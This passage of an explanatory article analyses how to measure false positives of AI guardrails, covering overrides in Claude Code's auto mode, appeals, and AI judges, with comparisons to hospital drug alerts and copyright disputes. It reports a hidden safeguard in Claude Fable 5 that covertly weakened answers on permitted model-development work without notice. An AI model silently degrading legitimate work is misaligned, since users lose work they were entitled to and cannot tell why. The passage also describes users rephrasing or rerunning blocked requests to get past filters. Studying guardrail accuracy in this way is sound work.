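| Tester approves | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention after approving many harmless requests. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start.

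The testers also worked in a test environment, where they had little to lose. A developer whose own database was at risk might read more carefully. On the other hand, the testers knew somebody was evaluating them, though not on what, and the commands were clearly dangerous. Subtler ones would probably be harder to catch.

The study's biggest limitation for estimating false positives is that it planted no harmless commands for comparison, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The results show that people miss dangerous commands, but they don't give a false positive rate for the people or the classifier.

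Anthropic has some evidence that users approve harmful actions in real work too. A model graded sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users generally choose their own mode, so some of the difference may come from the kind of work they were doing.

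### A likelihood ratio close to one

How much an override proves depends on how much more often people override wrong blocks than correct ones. Statisticians call this the likelihood ratio. If people override 97% of wrong blocks and 86% of correct ones, it is

$$\frac{P(\text{override} \mid \text{wrong block})}{P(\text{override} \mid \text{correct block})} = \frac{0.97}{0.86} \approx 1.13$$

Multiplying the odds that a block was wrong by this ratio gives the odds after an override. In the running example, 350 blocks are wrong and 150 are correct, so the odds start at 2.33 to 1. An override raises them to 2.63 to 1. The probability that the block was wrong therefore rises only from 70% to 72%, so the override gives the deployer almost no information.

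Here are the expected counts if users could override all 500 blocks:

| | Users override | Users don't | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong blocks | 340 | 10 | 350 |
| Correct blocks | 129 | 21 | 150 |
| Total | 469 | 31 | 500 |

A deployer who counted every override as a wrong block would report 469 wrong blocks, or 94% of all blocks. The override rate also barely depends on the filter's accuracy. People would override 86% of blocks if every block were correct and 97% if every block were wrong.

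In principle, the deployer can correct for this. Let $o$ be the share of blocks that people override, $a$ the share of wrong blocks they override and $c$ the share of correct blocks they override. Then

$$\text{false share of blocks} = \frac{o - c}{a - c} = \frac{0.937 - 0.86}{0.97 - 0.86} = 70\%$$

The denominator is so small that any error in $c$ changes the estimate a lot. Assuming that people override 80% of correct blocks gives an estimate of 81%, while assuming 90% gives 53%.

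The deployer would also have good reason to doubt both rates, because they come from different populations. The 97% describes real users approving all kinds of prompts in their own projects, so using it as the override rate for wrong blocks assumes that nearly all of those prompts were harmless. The 86% describes paid testers looking at planted commands. Neither group was responding to a block, which is itself a warning and might make people more careful. If real users overrode only half of the correct blocks, an override would raise the probability of a wrong block from 70% to 82%, which would be useful evidence but far from enough to label the block as wrong.

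Sometimes the person can't tell a harmless command from a harmful one. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a command to clear out old build files and recompile. In one project it deletes only the old files, and in another it deletes the source code, because the project's own script determines what the command does. Anyone who sees only the command is equally likely to approve it in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1.

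One experiment used 102 dangerous tasks, each paired with a safe twin that had the same request and command but a harmless script. An AI approver that read the whole conversation blocked the command in 61.8% of the safe twins. When it also saw what the command had done in a trial run, it blocked 1.0%. Showing people the effects might make their approvals more informative too, though the experiment didn't include human approvers.

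The deployer learns more from a block that a user leaves in place than from one the user overrides. In the example, users leave about 31 blocks in place, and only about a third of those are wrong. In March, Anthropic used this kind of evidence to build a test set of 52 dangerous actions, drawn partly from sessions in which an employee had denied the action.

### When doctors override drug alerts

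Hospitals have studied overrides for much longer. When a doctor orders a drug, software may warn about an allergy, the dose or an interaction with another drug, and the doctor can override the warning. Researchers have experts read patients' records and judge whether the override was appropriate.

*Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (Nanji, Seger and colleagues, 2017) covers three years of alerts at a 793-bed teaching hospital. Staff overrode 73.3% of them, and about 60% of the overrides were appropriate, as Becker's Hospital Review reported. Only 2.2% of overrides were appropriate for alerts suggesting a different drug because of the patient's kidneys, and 26.4% were appropriate for alerts based on age. Most overrides of allergy and duplicate-drug alerts were appropriate, according to Healthcare Dive. A hospital that counted every override as a false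 alarm would therefore be wrong for about 40% of overrides, and for almost all overrides of the kidney alerts.

Even an appropriate override doesn't prove that the alert was wrong. A doctor might sensibly prescribe two drugs that interact and order extra blood tests.

In other studies, the share of overrides that were appropriate depended heavily on the type of alert. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, reviewers judged 338 of 496 overrides (68.2%) of drug-interaction alerts in primary care appropriate. The sample came from the 62 staff with the highest override rates, so it may not be typical. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (Cho, Slight and colleagues, 2014) examined kidney-related dosing alerts. Doctors overrode 78.2% of these, but only 85 of 289 overrides (29.4%) were appropriate. Habitual overriders did slightly worse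 than occasional ones. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) covered 23 studies, in which between 29.4% and 100% of overrides were appropriate.

A study that reviews only overrides can't produce a likelihood ratio, because it leaves out the alerts that doctors obeyed. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) reviewed both kinds in a Seoul emergency department. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse judged whether the alert suited the patient in 382 cases, drawn from 20 types of alert that doctors often overrode. They judged the alert suitable in 14 of the 200 cases logged as overrides and 14 of the other 182, so a logged override was almost no evidence of whether an alert was suitable.

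But the log undercounted overrides, because many doctors cancelled an order after an alert and then placed it again. Park and colleagues counted a repeat order within 48 hours as an override, which raised the total to 355. Only 15 of those 355 alerts were appropriate for the patient, compared with 13 of the 27 that were not overridden.

With this better definition, the pattern matches the arithmetic above. An override raised the probability that an alert was irrelevant only from 92.7% to 95.8%, while about 52% of the alerts that doctors didn't override were irrelevant. The 52% figure rests on just 27 cases, and the reviewers often disagreed at first (kappa was 0.47 for alert relevance and 0.28 for whether the doctor responded well). Still, a guardrail log could easily contain the same mistake. If a user accepts a block and then runs the command by hand ten minutes later, the log should count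 that as an override.

### Overrides worth counting

An override is strong evidence that a block was wrong if people rarely override correct blocks. One way to discourage them is to require some effort, such as writing a reason that names the action. Suppose people then override 60% of the wrong blocks in the running example but only 5% of the correct ones. The likelihood ratio is 12, and about 97% of the overridden blocks are wrong.

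The extra effort also makes people give up on 140 of the 350 wrong blocks, so the total falls to about 218 overrides. Each override is good evidence that the block was wrong, but the total is still a poor count of wrong blocks.

Claude Code already has a similar requirement. A user's message can clear many blocks, but only if it describes the exact action. "Force-push this branch" authorises overwriting the branch's history, while "clean up the repo" doesn't. Typing such a description by reflex is harder than pressing a button. The classifier still sometimes treats an approval as broader than it is. In most of the missed dangers that Anthropic examined in March, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's consent as covering the action.

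Rare overrides are more informative than routine ones, because someone who overrides two blocks out of 40 is probably judging each one, while someone who overrides all 40 may not be reading them. A deployer could measure how informative its own users' overrides are by repeating Anthropic's experiment on them, with harmless and dangerous test commands that never run. Both rates in the likelihood ratio would then come from the same people.

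Accountability should also help, because an administrator who has to answer for a data leak has a reason to think before adding an exception. It doesn't guarantee good decisions, since doctors are responsible for their patients and still make many inappropriate overrides. But administrators make far fewer of these decisions than a doctor who faces alerts all day.

### Where 0.4% and 19.8% come from

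Anthropic's March post gives false positive rates for the two-stage auto mode classifier. A fast first stage leans towards blocking, and a slower second stage reasons about whatever the first one flags. On 10,000 real tool calls (actions such as running a command) by Anthropic employees, the false positive rate was 8.5% after the first stage and 0.4% for the full pipeline.

The post defines a false positive as a benign action that the classifier blocks, but it doesn't explain how Anthropic decided which calls were benign. If Anthropic treated all 10,000 as benign, the 0.4% is a block rate, and the false positive rate is probably a little lower. If people or a model judged the 40 or so blocked calls, the figure depends on how accurate those judgments were. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 0.3% to 0.5%.

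At a false positive rate of 0.4% per call, a session of 26 harmless calls would have a 10% chance of at least one wrong block. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a denial, and calls this evidence that the classifier is useful without slowing legitimate tasks. But false positives alone could produce that figure, so it doesn't show that any of the denials were correct.

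An independent test produced a much higher rate. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as cancelling old computing jobs or restarting failing services. Auto mode blocked 22 of the 111 safe actions, or 19.8%. However, 42 of the 111 were file edits inside the project, which the classifier never checks. Without them, the rate was 22 out of 69, or 31.9%.

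Much of the gap comes from the choice of tasks. Ji and colleagues placed permitted targets next to very similar forbidden ones, and more than half of the actions in their test were unsafe. Most of an ordinary developer's commands are not nearly so similar to forbidden ones. Restarting services accounted for 13 of the 22 wrong blocks, and the agent's repeated attempts at blocked commands inflated the count. The rate was 34.8% on the high-risk versions of the tasks and 9.2% on the low-risk ones.

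The labelling also differed. A fixed rule listed the targets each request authorised, and the AI model Claude Opus compared every action with that list. A person checked 50 of its verdicts and agreed with 44. This is far more explicit than Anthropic's account, but the rule differs slightly from Anthropic's policy. One of the vaguest requests is just a remark that an old job "could use attention", and the rule counts cancelling that job as authorised. Anthropic tells its classifier to treat anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised, so Anthropic might consider it correct to block the cancellation. Some of the 22 wrong blocks may reflect this difference in policy.

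Wu and colleagues needed no judge, because blocking a safe twin is wrong by construction. Auto mode blocked the command in four of their 102 safe twins, or 3.9%, with a 95% interval from about 1.5% to 10%. They ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as the classifier instead of Anthropic's, so the result reflects the design more than the product.

| Test | What it counts | How it decides what is safe | False positive rate |
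| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 10,000 real tool calls | Not explained | 0.4% |
| Wu and colleagues | 102 tasks with harmless scripts | Safe by construction | 3.9% |
| Ji and colleagues | 111 safe actions in ambiguous tasks | Fixed rule, applied by an AI model | 19.8% |

Anthropic's figure is the most relevant of the three to everyday use because it comes from real traffic, but its labels are the least documented. A company whose agents often restart live services should expect a rate higher than 0.4%. It can't work out how much higher from the other two tests, because that depends on how often its own commands resemble the ones tested.

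## Appeals and complaints: who speaks up

Users usually can't override a misuse filter, so they can only ask the deployer to review a block. An appeal takes more effort than clicking "allow", and someone rules on it, so a successful appeal is fairly good evidence that the block was wrong. But few people appeal, and the deployer can't tell from the appeals how many other users had equally good reason to appeal.

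### From a wrong block to a reversal

A wrong block ends up in the records as a reversal only if the user notices it, knows where to appeal, thinks an appeal is worth the effort and persuades a reviewer. The 500 daily blocks in the running example might pass through these steps as follows:

| | Wrong blocks | Correct blocks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All blocks | 350 | 150 |
| User notices the block | 280 | 120 |
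| User knows where to appeal | 140 | 60 |
| User appeals | 28 | 6 |
| Reviewer reverses the block | 26 | 0 |

Users appeal 34 blocks and win 26 of the appeals (76%). The reviewers make two mistakes, both times rejecting an appeal that should have succeeded.

Each step filters out some kinds of users more than others. A program that sends requests automatically may discard the error message, so nobody sees the block. A student who opens the assistant once a month is less likely to know about an appeal form than an engineer who uses it all day. Someone who needs an answer in five minutes will probably rephrase the question or try another product rather than wait until next week for a ruling. A reviewer may also reject a good case because the user explained it badly.

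In the example, 300 of the 350 wrong blocks fall on security engineers. If the engineers also send 27 of the 28 justified appeals, they appeal 9% of their wrong blocks, while everyone else appeals 2%. The deployer then receives only one appeal a day about the other 50 wrong blocks. Engineers might instead appeal less often than everyone else, because they run into the filter every morning and stopped appealing long ago.

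### What 34 appeals can prove

If the deployer treats every ruling as correct, it knows of 26 wrong blocks and eight correct ones, but nothing about the other 466. The false share of all blocks could therefore be anywhere from 26 / 500, or 5%, if those 466 were all correct, to 492 / 500, or 98%, if they were all wrong.

In general, with $B$ blocks, $A$ appeals and $S$ successful appeals,

$$\frac{S}{B} \;\le\; \text{false share of blocks} \;\le\; 1 - \frac{A - S}{B}$$

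The gap between the two bounds is $1 - A/B$, the share of blocks that nobody appealed, which is 93% here. Better reviewers would hardly help, since eliminating their two mistakes would only shift the range from 5.2%–98.4% to 5.6%–98.8%.

The success rate of 76% is close to the true false share of 70%, but only by luck. Each of these three days produces the same 34 appeals and 26 reversals, with every ruling correct:

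| Wrong blocks | False share of blocks | Appealed, of wrong blocks | Appealed, of correct blocks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 52 | 10% | 50% | 2% |
| 350 | 70% | 7% | 5% |
| 480 | 96% | 5% | 40% |

Most people with something to hide avoid drawing attention to themselves when an appeals process first opens, but they eventually appeal routinely because they have nothing to lose.

The appeal rate is no better as a measure, because it depends partly on how easy it is to appeal. Users appeal only 7% of the blocks in the example, but this doesn't mean they accepted the other 93%. If the deployer moved the appeal link from the block notice to a help page, appeals might drop by half with no change to the filter. The success rate might even rise, because only users with the clearest cases would still look for the form.

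To estimate how many of the 466 blocks without an appeal were wrong, the deployer has to review a random sample of them. A sample of 100 would typically contain 69 wrong blocks. Scaling that rate up to all 466 and adding the 26 reversals gives an estimate of about 348 wrong blocks, close to the true 350.

One advantage of appeals over sampled review is that users can supply facts that aren't in the log. For example, a hospital pharmacist can explain why they asked about lethal doses. Someone planning a poisoning could give the same explanation, so the reviewer may need some proof of employment.

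### YouTube's 12.8 million disputes

YouTube's Content ID has the same problem at a much larger scale. Copyright holders supply copies of their works, and the system makes a claim on any uploaded video that matches one. In 2025 it made 2.5 billion claims, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. Uploaders disputed 12.8 million of them, or 0.51%, and won 67% of those disputes.

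With these figures, the formula gives a share of wrong claims between 0.35% and 99.8%. Even the lower figure is uncertain, because no neutral reviewer rules on a dispute. The claimant has 30 days to decide whether to keep the claim. Google's *Highlights from the YouTube Copyright Transparency Report* explains that uploaders win because claimants either release the claim or fail to respond in time. Some uploaders may therefore have won against valid claims that nobody defended, while others may have lost to wrong claims that the claimant insisted on keeping. Uploaders who appealed after losing a dispute won 75% of the time.

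People have drawn opposite conclusions from figures like these. When YouTube published its first report, covering early 2021, its *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* pointed to the low level of disputes, especially for automatic detection. EFF, a digital-rights group, listed the same figures, including the 60% of disputes that uploaders won, and argued that users can't show their anger by leaving because in practice they have nowhere else to go.

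An audit can measure false positives without relying on dispute figures. For *Out of Tune*, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert uploaded several thousand private videos whose copyright status they knew in advance. Content ID flagged 45% of the videos it should have left alone. The researchers blame copyright trolls, who claim works they have no right to, more than the matching technology. The 45% is a false positive rate for the works they chose, so it isn't comparable with the bounds above and doesn't describe YouTube as a whole. But it casts doubt on the idea that a dispute rate of half a percent means few mistakes.

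Dispute rates probably differ in large part because some users have more to lose than others. In over 90% of Content ID claims, rights holders leave the video up and collect the advertising money. When they instead use YouTube's webform to have a video removed, uploaders contest 9.9% of the removals, about 19 times the rate for Content ID. Webform requests may also be less accurate, since YouTube's staff judged more than 6% of them to be likely false claims of ownership. In 2024, uploaders disputed 1.13% of manual Content ID claims and 0.54% of automated ones, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*. People may make worse claims than the software does, or they may make them against videos whose uploaders care more.

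Uploaders can dispute a claim at any time, so Google waits three months after a reporting period before counting the disputes. A guardrail deployer should likewise group appeals by the date of the block and allow time for them to arrive before counting. Otherwise last week's blocks will seem to have caused fewer complaints than last quarter's.

### Takedown notices that go unanswered

The same pattern appears in ordinary copyright notices. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a copyright holder can ask an online service to remove material. The user who posted it can reply with a counter-notice, and the service may restore it unless the copyright holder sues within ten days.

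Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016), in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, interviewed or surveyed nearly three dozen online services and senders of notices. Only one reported more than a handful of counter-notices a year. Many had none, including some large services that handle thousands of takedown notices.

Urban and colleagues also had law students read a random sample of notices from a set of more than 108 million requests. Nearly 30% were of questionable validity. The firmest figure is the 4.2% in which the material clearly didn't match the copyrighted work, which would be about 4.5 million requests in the whole set. WILMap's *DMCA Classic, DMCA Turbo* (2016) gives the example of a notice sent on behalf of the singer Usher against a site hosting "The Fall of the House of Usher".

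The comparison is inexact. Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* rightly objects that the sample consists mostly of notices to Google, so the 30% doesn't apply to all takedown requests. Most of the sampled notices concerned web search, and the law doesn't require search engines to tell a site about a complaint. Many of the sites never had a realistic chance to reply, so their silence can't count as agreement.

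Users who hear about a notice have other reasons to stay silent. Services told Urban and colleagues that the typical user knows little about copyright law and finds the notice frightening. A counter-notice also reveals the user's name and address to the complainant, and the material stays down for at least ten days. One service that closes accounts after three notices said that users typically don't reply to the first two but are much more eager to reply after the third. The third notice may be just as accurate as the first, but by then the user could lose the account.

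Some counter-notices come from people without a good case. One copyright holder had sent Google nearly 9,000 notices and received seven counter-notices in two years. Two resulted from the copyright holder's own administrative errors, and the other five came from Russian or Ukrainian file-sharing sites whose operators knew nobody would sue them there.

### Appeals under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to offer appeals and publish the results. Article 20 lets users complain to the platform for free. Article 21 lets them take the dispute to a certified outside body, whose decision doesn't bind the platform. Article 15 also requires providers to report the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation.

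Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, added up the figures in the largest platforms' reports for the second half of 2025. Of 45.3 million complaints with a published outcome, 17.7 million (39%) led the platforms to reverse their decision at least in part. Over the DSA's first two years, platforms reversed 30% of 165 million appealed decisions, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

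Maynard describes the reversal rate as the closest thing in the DSA to an error rate that platforms calculate themselves. But it is the success rate of appeals, and its denominator leaves out uncontested decisions. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, counted 630 million moderation actions on the eight largest social networks in the same six months. Even if all 45.3 million complaints concerned those actions, the share of wrong decisions could be anywhere from 3% to 96%. Some of the complaints were about marketplaces, so the real range is wider.

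Reversal rates also vary far too much between companies to be a common measure of accuracy:

| Service | Complaints decided | Reversed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SHEIN | 514,510 | 93.5% |
| Amazon | 427,067 | 67.1% |
| TikTok | 15,411,338 | 46.2% |
| Snapchat | 130,767 | 11.8% |
| YouTube | 7,012,932 | 9.6% |

A seller on SHEIN, an online shop, can easily win an appeal by sending in a missing safety certificate, even if the removal was right at the time. These figures therefore don't show that SHEIN is wrong in nine out of ten removals. YouTube made 1.5 million of the 1.65 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints". If unfounded complaints are that common there, they lower its reversal rate however accurate its removals are. The threat of suspension may also discourage some people with good cases from complaining.

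A reversal can also mean that the platform removed too little. People who report a post can complain under Article 20 if the platform leaves it up. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the outside bodies, also accepts disputes over content left up that may break the rules, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). A count of wrong blocks would have to exclude reversals of decisions to leave content up.

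Very few users take a complaint to an outside body. Maynard counts 14,989 such disputes, about one for every 3,000 complaints the platforms decided. Of the 7,770 that reached a decision, 85.5% went against the platform. Six months earlier, outside bodies had overturned 52% of closed cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. A different mix of platforms and cases, or a different way of counting, could explain the jump more easily than a sharp decline in moderation over six months. Users who persist this long also tend to have strong cases, although, as Maynard notes, the data can't confirm this.

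The error rates under Article 15 should be more useful, because they don't have to depend on complaints. A provider can estimate its error rate by sampling automated decisions, much as Meta does with removals. If it divided successful complaints by all automated decisions instead, it would report only the lower bound. Two providers could then publish very different rates for equally accurate systems.

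Standard templates came into force in July 2025. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reporting rules under the Digital Services Act now in effect* (2025) presents them as a step towards comparable reports, but they haven't achieved that yet. Trujillo and colleagues found problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness at all eight social networks, and some of the companies gave the EU contrasting information through different channels. X, for example, submitted almost no records for the first 56 days of the period.

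### Appeals against bans at Anthropic

AI developers publish some appeal figures too. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) covers banned accounts in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic has published the same figures for the previous six months:

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
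| Bans overturned | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals as a share of bans | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| Overturned, share of appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Overturned, share of bans | 0.12% | 0.37% |

Bans and appeals both rose almost eightfold, but the share of appeals that succeeded more than tripled. That increase could reflect more wrongful bans, more generous reviewers, or a new group of users with stronger cases. If the rulings are right, at least 0.37% of the bans in 2026 were wrong. The figures provide almost no upper limit, because users did not appeal 96.5% of the bans. Many of those accounts may well have belonged to spammers who opened new ones.

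The two periods overlap, since users may appeal a ban from the period before and some appeals may still be undecided. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* warns of slower replies than usual because of a recent launch. Users have to log in with the banned account to reach the appeal form, which excludes anyone who has lost access to that account.

A ban is a much bigger loss than a blocked request, so the banned users had more reason to appeal. These figures wouldn't include wrong blocks that left the account open.

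### The Fable 5 safeguard that users couldn't see

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, one of its safeguards was invisible to users. It targeted requests about developing frontier language models, such as building training systems or designing specialised chips. Unlike the cyber and biology filters, it made Fable 5's answers less useful without triggering a fallback or notice.

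Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the passage on the safeguard from the system card, Anthropic's safety document for the model. The safeguard's possible methods included changing the user's prompt, steering the model's internal activations and fine-tuning a small part of the model. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

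Like any block rate, the 0.03% doesn't measure what share of the affected requests were legitimate. The safeguard could also affect a few customers heavily even though the overall rate is low. If all the affected traffic came from 0.1% of organisations and they sent an average number of requests, the safeguard would weaken 30% of their answers. AI developers probably send more requests than average, which would make their share of weakened answers lower.

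Anthropic said it added the safeguard because it was concerned that recent models could speed up their own development. Its terms already banned using Claude to build competing models, and it wanted to avoid helping the people most willing to break those terms. In *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, ClaudeDevs explained on the company's behalf that it hid the safeguard because users can probe a visible one for weaknesses, so a visible one has to be more robust and takes longer to build. Anthropic could aim a hidden one more narrowly, and so release the model quickly with "very few false positives".

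The argument is reasonable as far as it goes, but hiding the filter also removes the evidence of whether it makes few mistakes. In the table of steps above, the number of users who notice the block falls to zero, as does every number below it. With no appeals, the formula allows any false share from 0% to 100%. Anthropic could still have reviewed a sample itself, but its customers had no way to contest the result.

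Ready (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, objected to hidden restrictions from a user's perspective. Ready trains small models for a travel app, and pointed out that many ordinary software companies now do similar work. If Claude gave bad advice on such a project, Ready couldn't tell whether the model was confused, the problem had no solution, or a hidden restriction had affected the answer. An engineer who sees a block at least knows to look for help elsewhere, but one who gets a weakened answer can spend days on the wrong approach.

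Others objected to the power the policy gave Anthropic. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the researcher Nathan Lambert called the policy anti-science. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own research while sabotaging everyone else's. These critics would presumably have objected even if the safeguard had applied the policy without error.

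People began protesting within hours of the release because of the paragraph in the system card, not because they had noticed weakened answers. If Anthropic had left it out, they might never have complained.

Anthropic reversed the decision within two days and apologised for making the wrong tradeoff. Flagged requests would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, and developers using the API would get a reason for each refusal. ClaudeDevs also listed ways to report a mistake: a feedback command in Claude Code, a thumbs-down on the fallback in the Claude apps, and an appeal form for API requests. Anthropic warned that making the safeguard visible would mean more false positives while the company improved the classifiers.

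So complaints about this safeguard could rise both because it would probably make more mistakes and because users could now see them. A deployer who compared complaints before and after such a change couldn't separate the two effects.

### Retries, thumbs-down and leaving

Users who never appeal a block may still react to it by rephrasing the request, retrying it, clicking thumbs-down, switching to another model or cancelling their subscription. The deployer can easily log most of these reactions, but attackers react in many of the same ways.

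An attacker may be more likely than a student with homework to rephrase a blocked prompt. Suppose users in the running example rephrase after 60% of the wrong blocks and 80% of the correct ones. That makes 210 wrong blocks and 120 correct ones, so 64% of the blocks followed by rephrasing are wrong, compared with 70% of all blocks. Under these assumptions, rephrasing is weak evidence that the filter was right.

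A blocked request followed by a similar one that passes is only weak evidence that the first block was a false positive. A student may have explained what the question was for, or an attacker may have found a better disguise, and both leave the same pattern in the log. A reviewer who reads both versions can sometimes tell which happened, so these pairs are worth sampling.

One user replied to ClaudeDevs that after each automatic switch to Opus, they had to stop it, select Fable again and retry. A quick switch back shows that the user didn't want the substitute, but it doesn't show that the guardrail was wrong, because someone seeking a working exploit wouldn't want the substitute either. The deployer should also count users instead of attempts, so that one person who retries ten times isn't counted as ten people.

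A thumbs-down on a fallback is more specific, especially if the deployer has told users that it means "this block was a mistake". Some people will still click it because the older model gave a poor answer. Others will be wrongly blocked but not click anything because the answer was good enough. A separate button for "wrongly blocked" would remove some of the confusion, although people who were rightly blocked could press it too.

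Users who leave stop complaining, so a filter that drives people away can produce fewer complaints every month. The deployer could compare accounts whose requests scored just above the blocking threshold with accounts whose requests scored just below it, since the two groups should be much alike except for the block. If 8% of the first group and 5% of the second cancel within a month, the block probably caused the difference. This shows how many customers the deployer loses because of blocks, but not how many blocks were wrong, because some of those customers may have been attackers.

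Complaints on social media come from people who have an audience and are free to describe their work. An engineer who can't reveal a client's code can't post the blocked request. Groups can also organise false reports. Counting posts is therefore a poor way to estimate the false positive rate, but a single post can contain a useful example. When Fable 5 came out, Valentina Palmiotti, who heads offensive security research at IBM, wrote that it refused even to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, another security expert, said that asking it to "write secure code" triggered the safeguards. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* quotes both.

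A deployer can check complaints like these by running "write secure code" and a few hundred variations through the filter, then searching the logs for similar requests to find out how many users the problem affects.

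## AI judges, and traffic that nobody may read

Users appeal only a few blocks, and reviewers have time to read perhaps a hundred, but a language model can cheaply label all 500 of the day's blocks. Engineers call a model used this way an AI judge. The deployer gives it the written policy, the conversation and the account's access tier, and asks whether the policy was meant to allow the request. The judge makes mistakes too, however, and they don't average out as it labels more blocks.

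### Correcting the judge's count

Suppose the judge recognises 80% of the wrong blocks in the running example and mislabels 10% of the correct ones:

| | Judge labels "wrong" | Judge labels "correct" | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong blocks | 280 | 70 | 350 |
| Correct blocks | 15 | 135 | 150 |
| Total | 295 | 205 | 500 |

The judge labels 295 blocks as wrong, or 59%, while the true share is 70%. Its two kinds of mistake would cancel only if exactly a third of the blocks were wrong. The count is too low above that share and too high below it. The count also understates change. If the deployer improved the filter so that only 20% of blocks were wrong, the judge's figure would fall from 59% to 24%, a drop of 35 points when the true drop was 50.

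Rogan and Gladen published a correction for this in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to AI judges. Let $\theta$ be the false share of blocks, $r$ the share of blocks that the judge labels wrong, $s$ the share of wrong blocks it recognises and $u$ the share of correct blocks it mislabels. Then

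$$\theta = \frac{r-u}{s-u} = \frac{0.59-0.10}{0.80-0.10} = 70\%$$

The formula is the same as for overrides, but the denominator, $s-u$, is 0.70 instead of 0.11. Statisticians call $s-u$ Youden's $J$, and it is zero for a judge that guesses.

The deployer doesn't know $s$ and $u$, so it has to estimate them by comparing the judge with human reviewers. If reviewers read 100 random blocks and find 70 wrong, the estimate of $s$ rests on 70 cases and the estimate of $u$ on only 30. Each could easily be off by five percentage points, which moves the answer:

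| Estimated $s$ | Estimated $u$ | Corrected false share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 10% | 70% |
| 85% | 10% | 65% |
| 75% | 10% | 75% |
| 80% | 5% | 72% |
| 80% | 15% | 68% |

If the judge labels $n$ blocks, and the reviewers' sample contains $m_1$ wrong blocks and $m_0$ correct ones, the variance of the corrected figure is approximately

$$\frac{1}{(s-u)^2}\left[\frac{r(1-r)}{n} + \frac{\theta^2 s(1-s)}{m_1} + \frac{(1-\theta)^2 u(1-u)}{m_0}\right]$$

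With a month of 15,000 judged blocks and 100 reviewed ones, this gives a 95% margin of about ±10.5 points. The deployer would have done better to use only the reviewers' result, 70 wrong out of 100, which has a margin of ±9.0 points.

This also happens with real data. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and none would have given a more precise corrected estimate than the human votes alone. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, a judge did. The correction removes the bias in both cases, but whether the judge saves human work depends on how good it is at the particular task.

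### Many judge labels and a few human ones

There is a more efficient way to use the same 100 human verdicts. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, don't estimate the judge's two error rates at all. They measure how far its overall count is off on the reviewed cases and adjust the large count by that amount. Let $J_i$ be 1 if the judge labels block $i$ wrong, and $H_j$ be 1 if the human reviewer does. With $n$ unreviewed blocks and $m$ reviewed ones,

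$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J_i \;-\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(J_j - H_j)$$

In the example, the judge labels 59% of the unreviewed blocks as wrong. Among the 100 reviewed blocks, it labels 59 as wrong and the reviewers label 70, so its rate is 11 percentage points too low. Adding 11 points to the judge's 59% for the unreviewed blocks gives a corrected estimate of 70%. The correction doesn't depend on why the judge errs, but the reviewed blocks must be a random sample of the same traffic.

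Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that in large samples this estimate has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen one. It can still do worse than human labels alone if the judge is poor. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fixed that by adding a weight $\lambda$ to the judge's contribution:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} H_j + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J_i - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} J_j\right)$$

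At $\lambda = 1$ this is the original method, and at $\lambda = 0$ it ignores the judge. The best value for the judge in the example is about 0.6. Here are the 95% margins for 100 human verdicts and a month of blocks, with that judge and with a much weaker one:

| Method | $s$ = 80%, $u$ = 10% | $s$ = 60%, $u$ = 40% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human verdicts alone | ±9.0 points | ±9.0 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±10.5 points | ±48 points |
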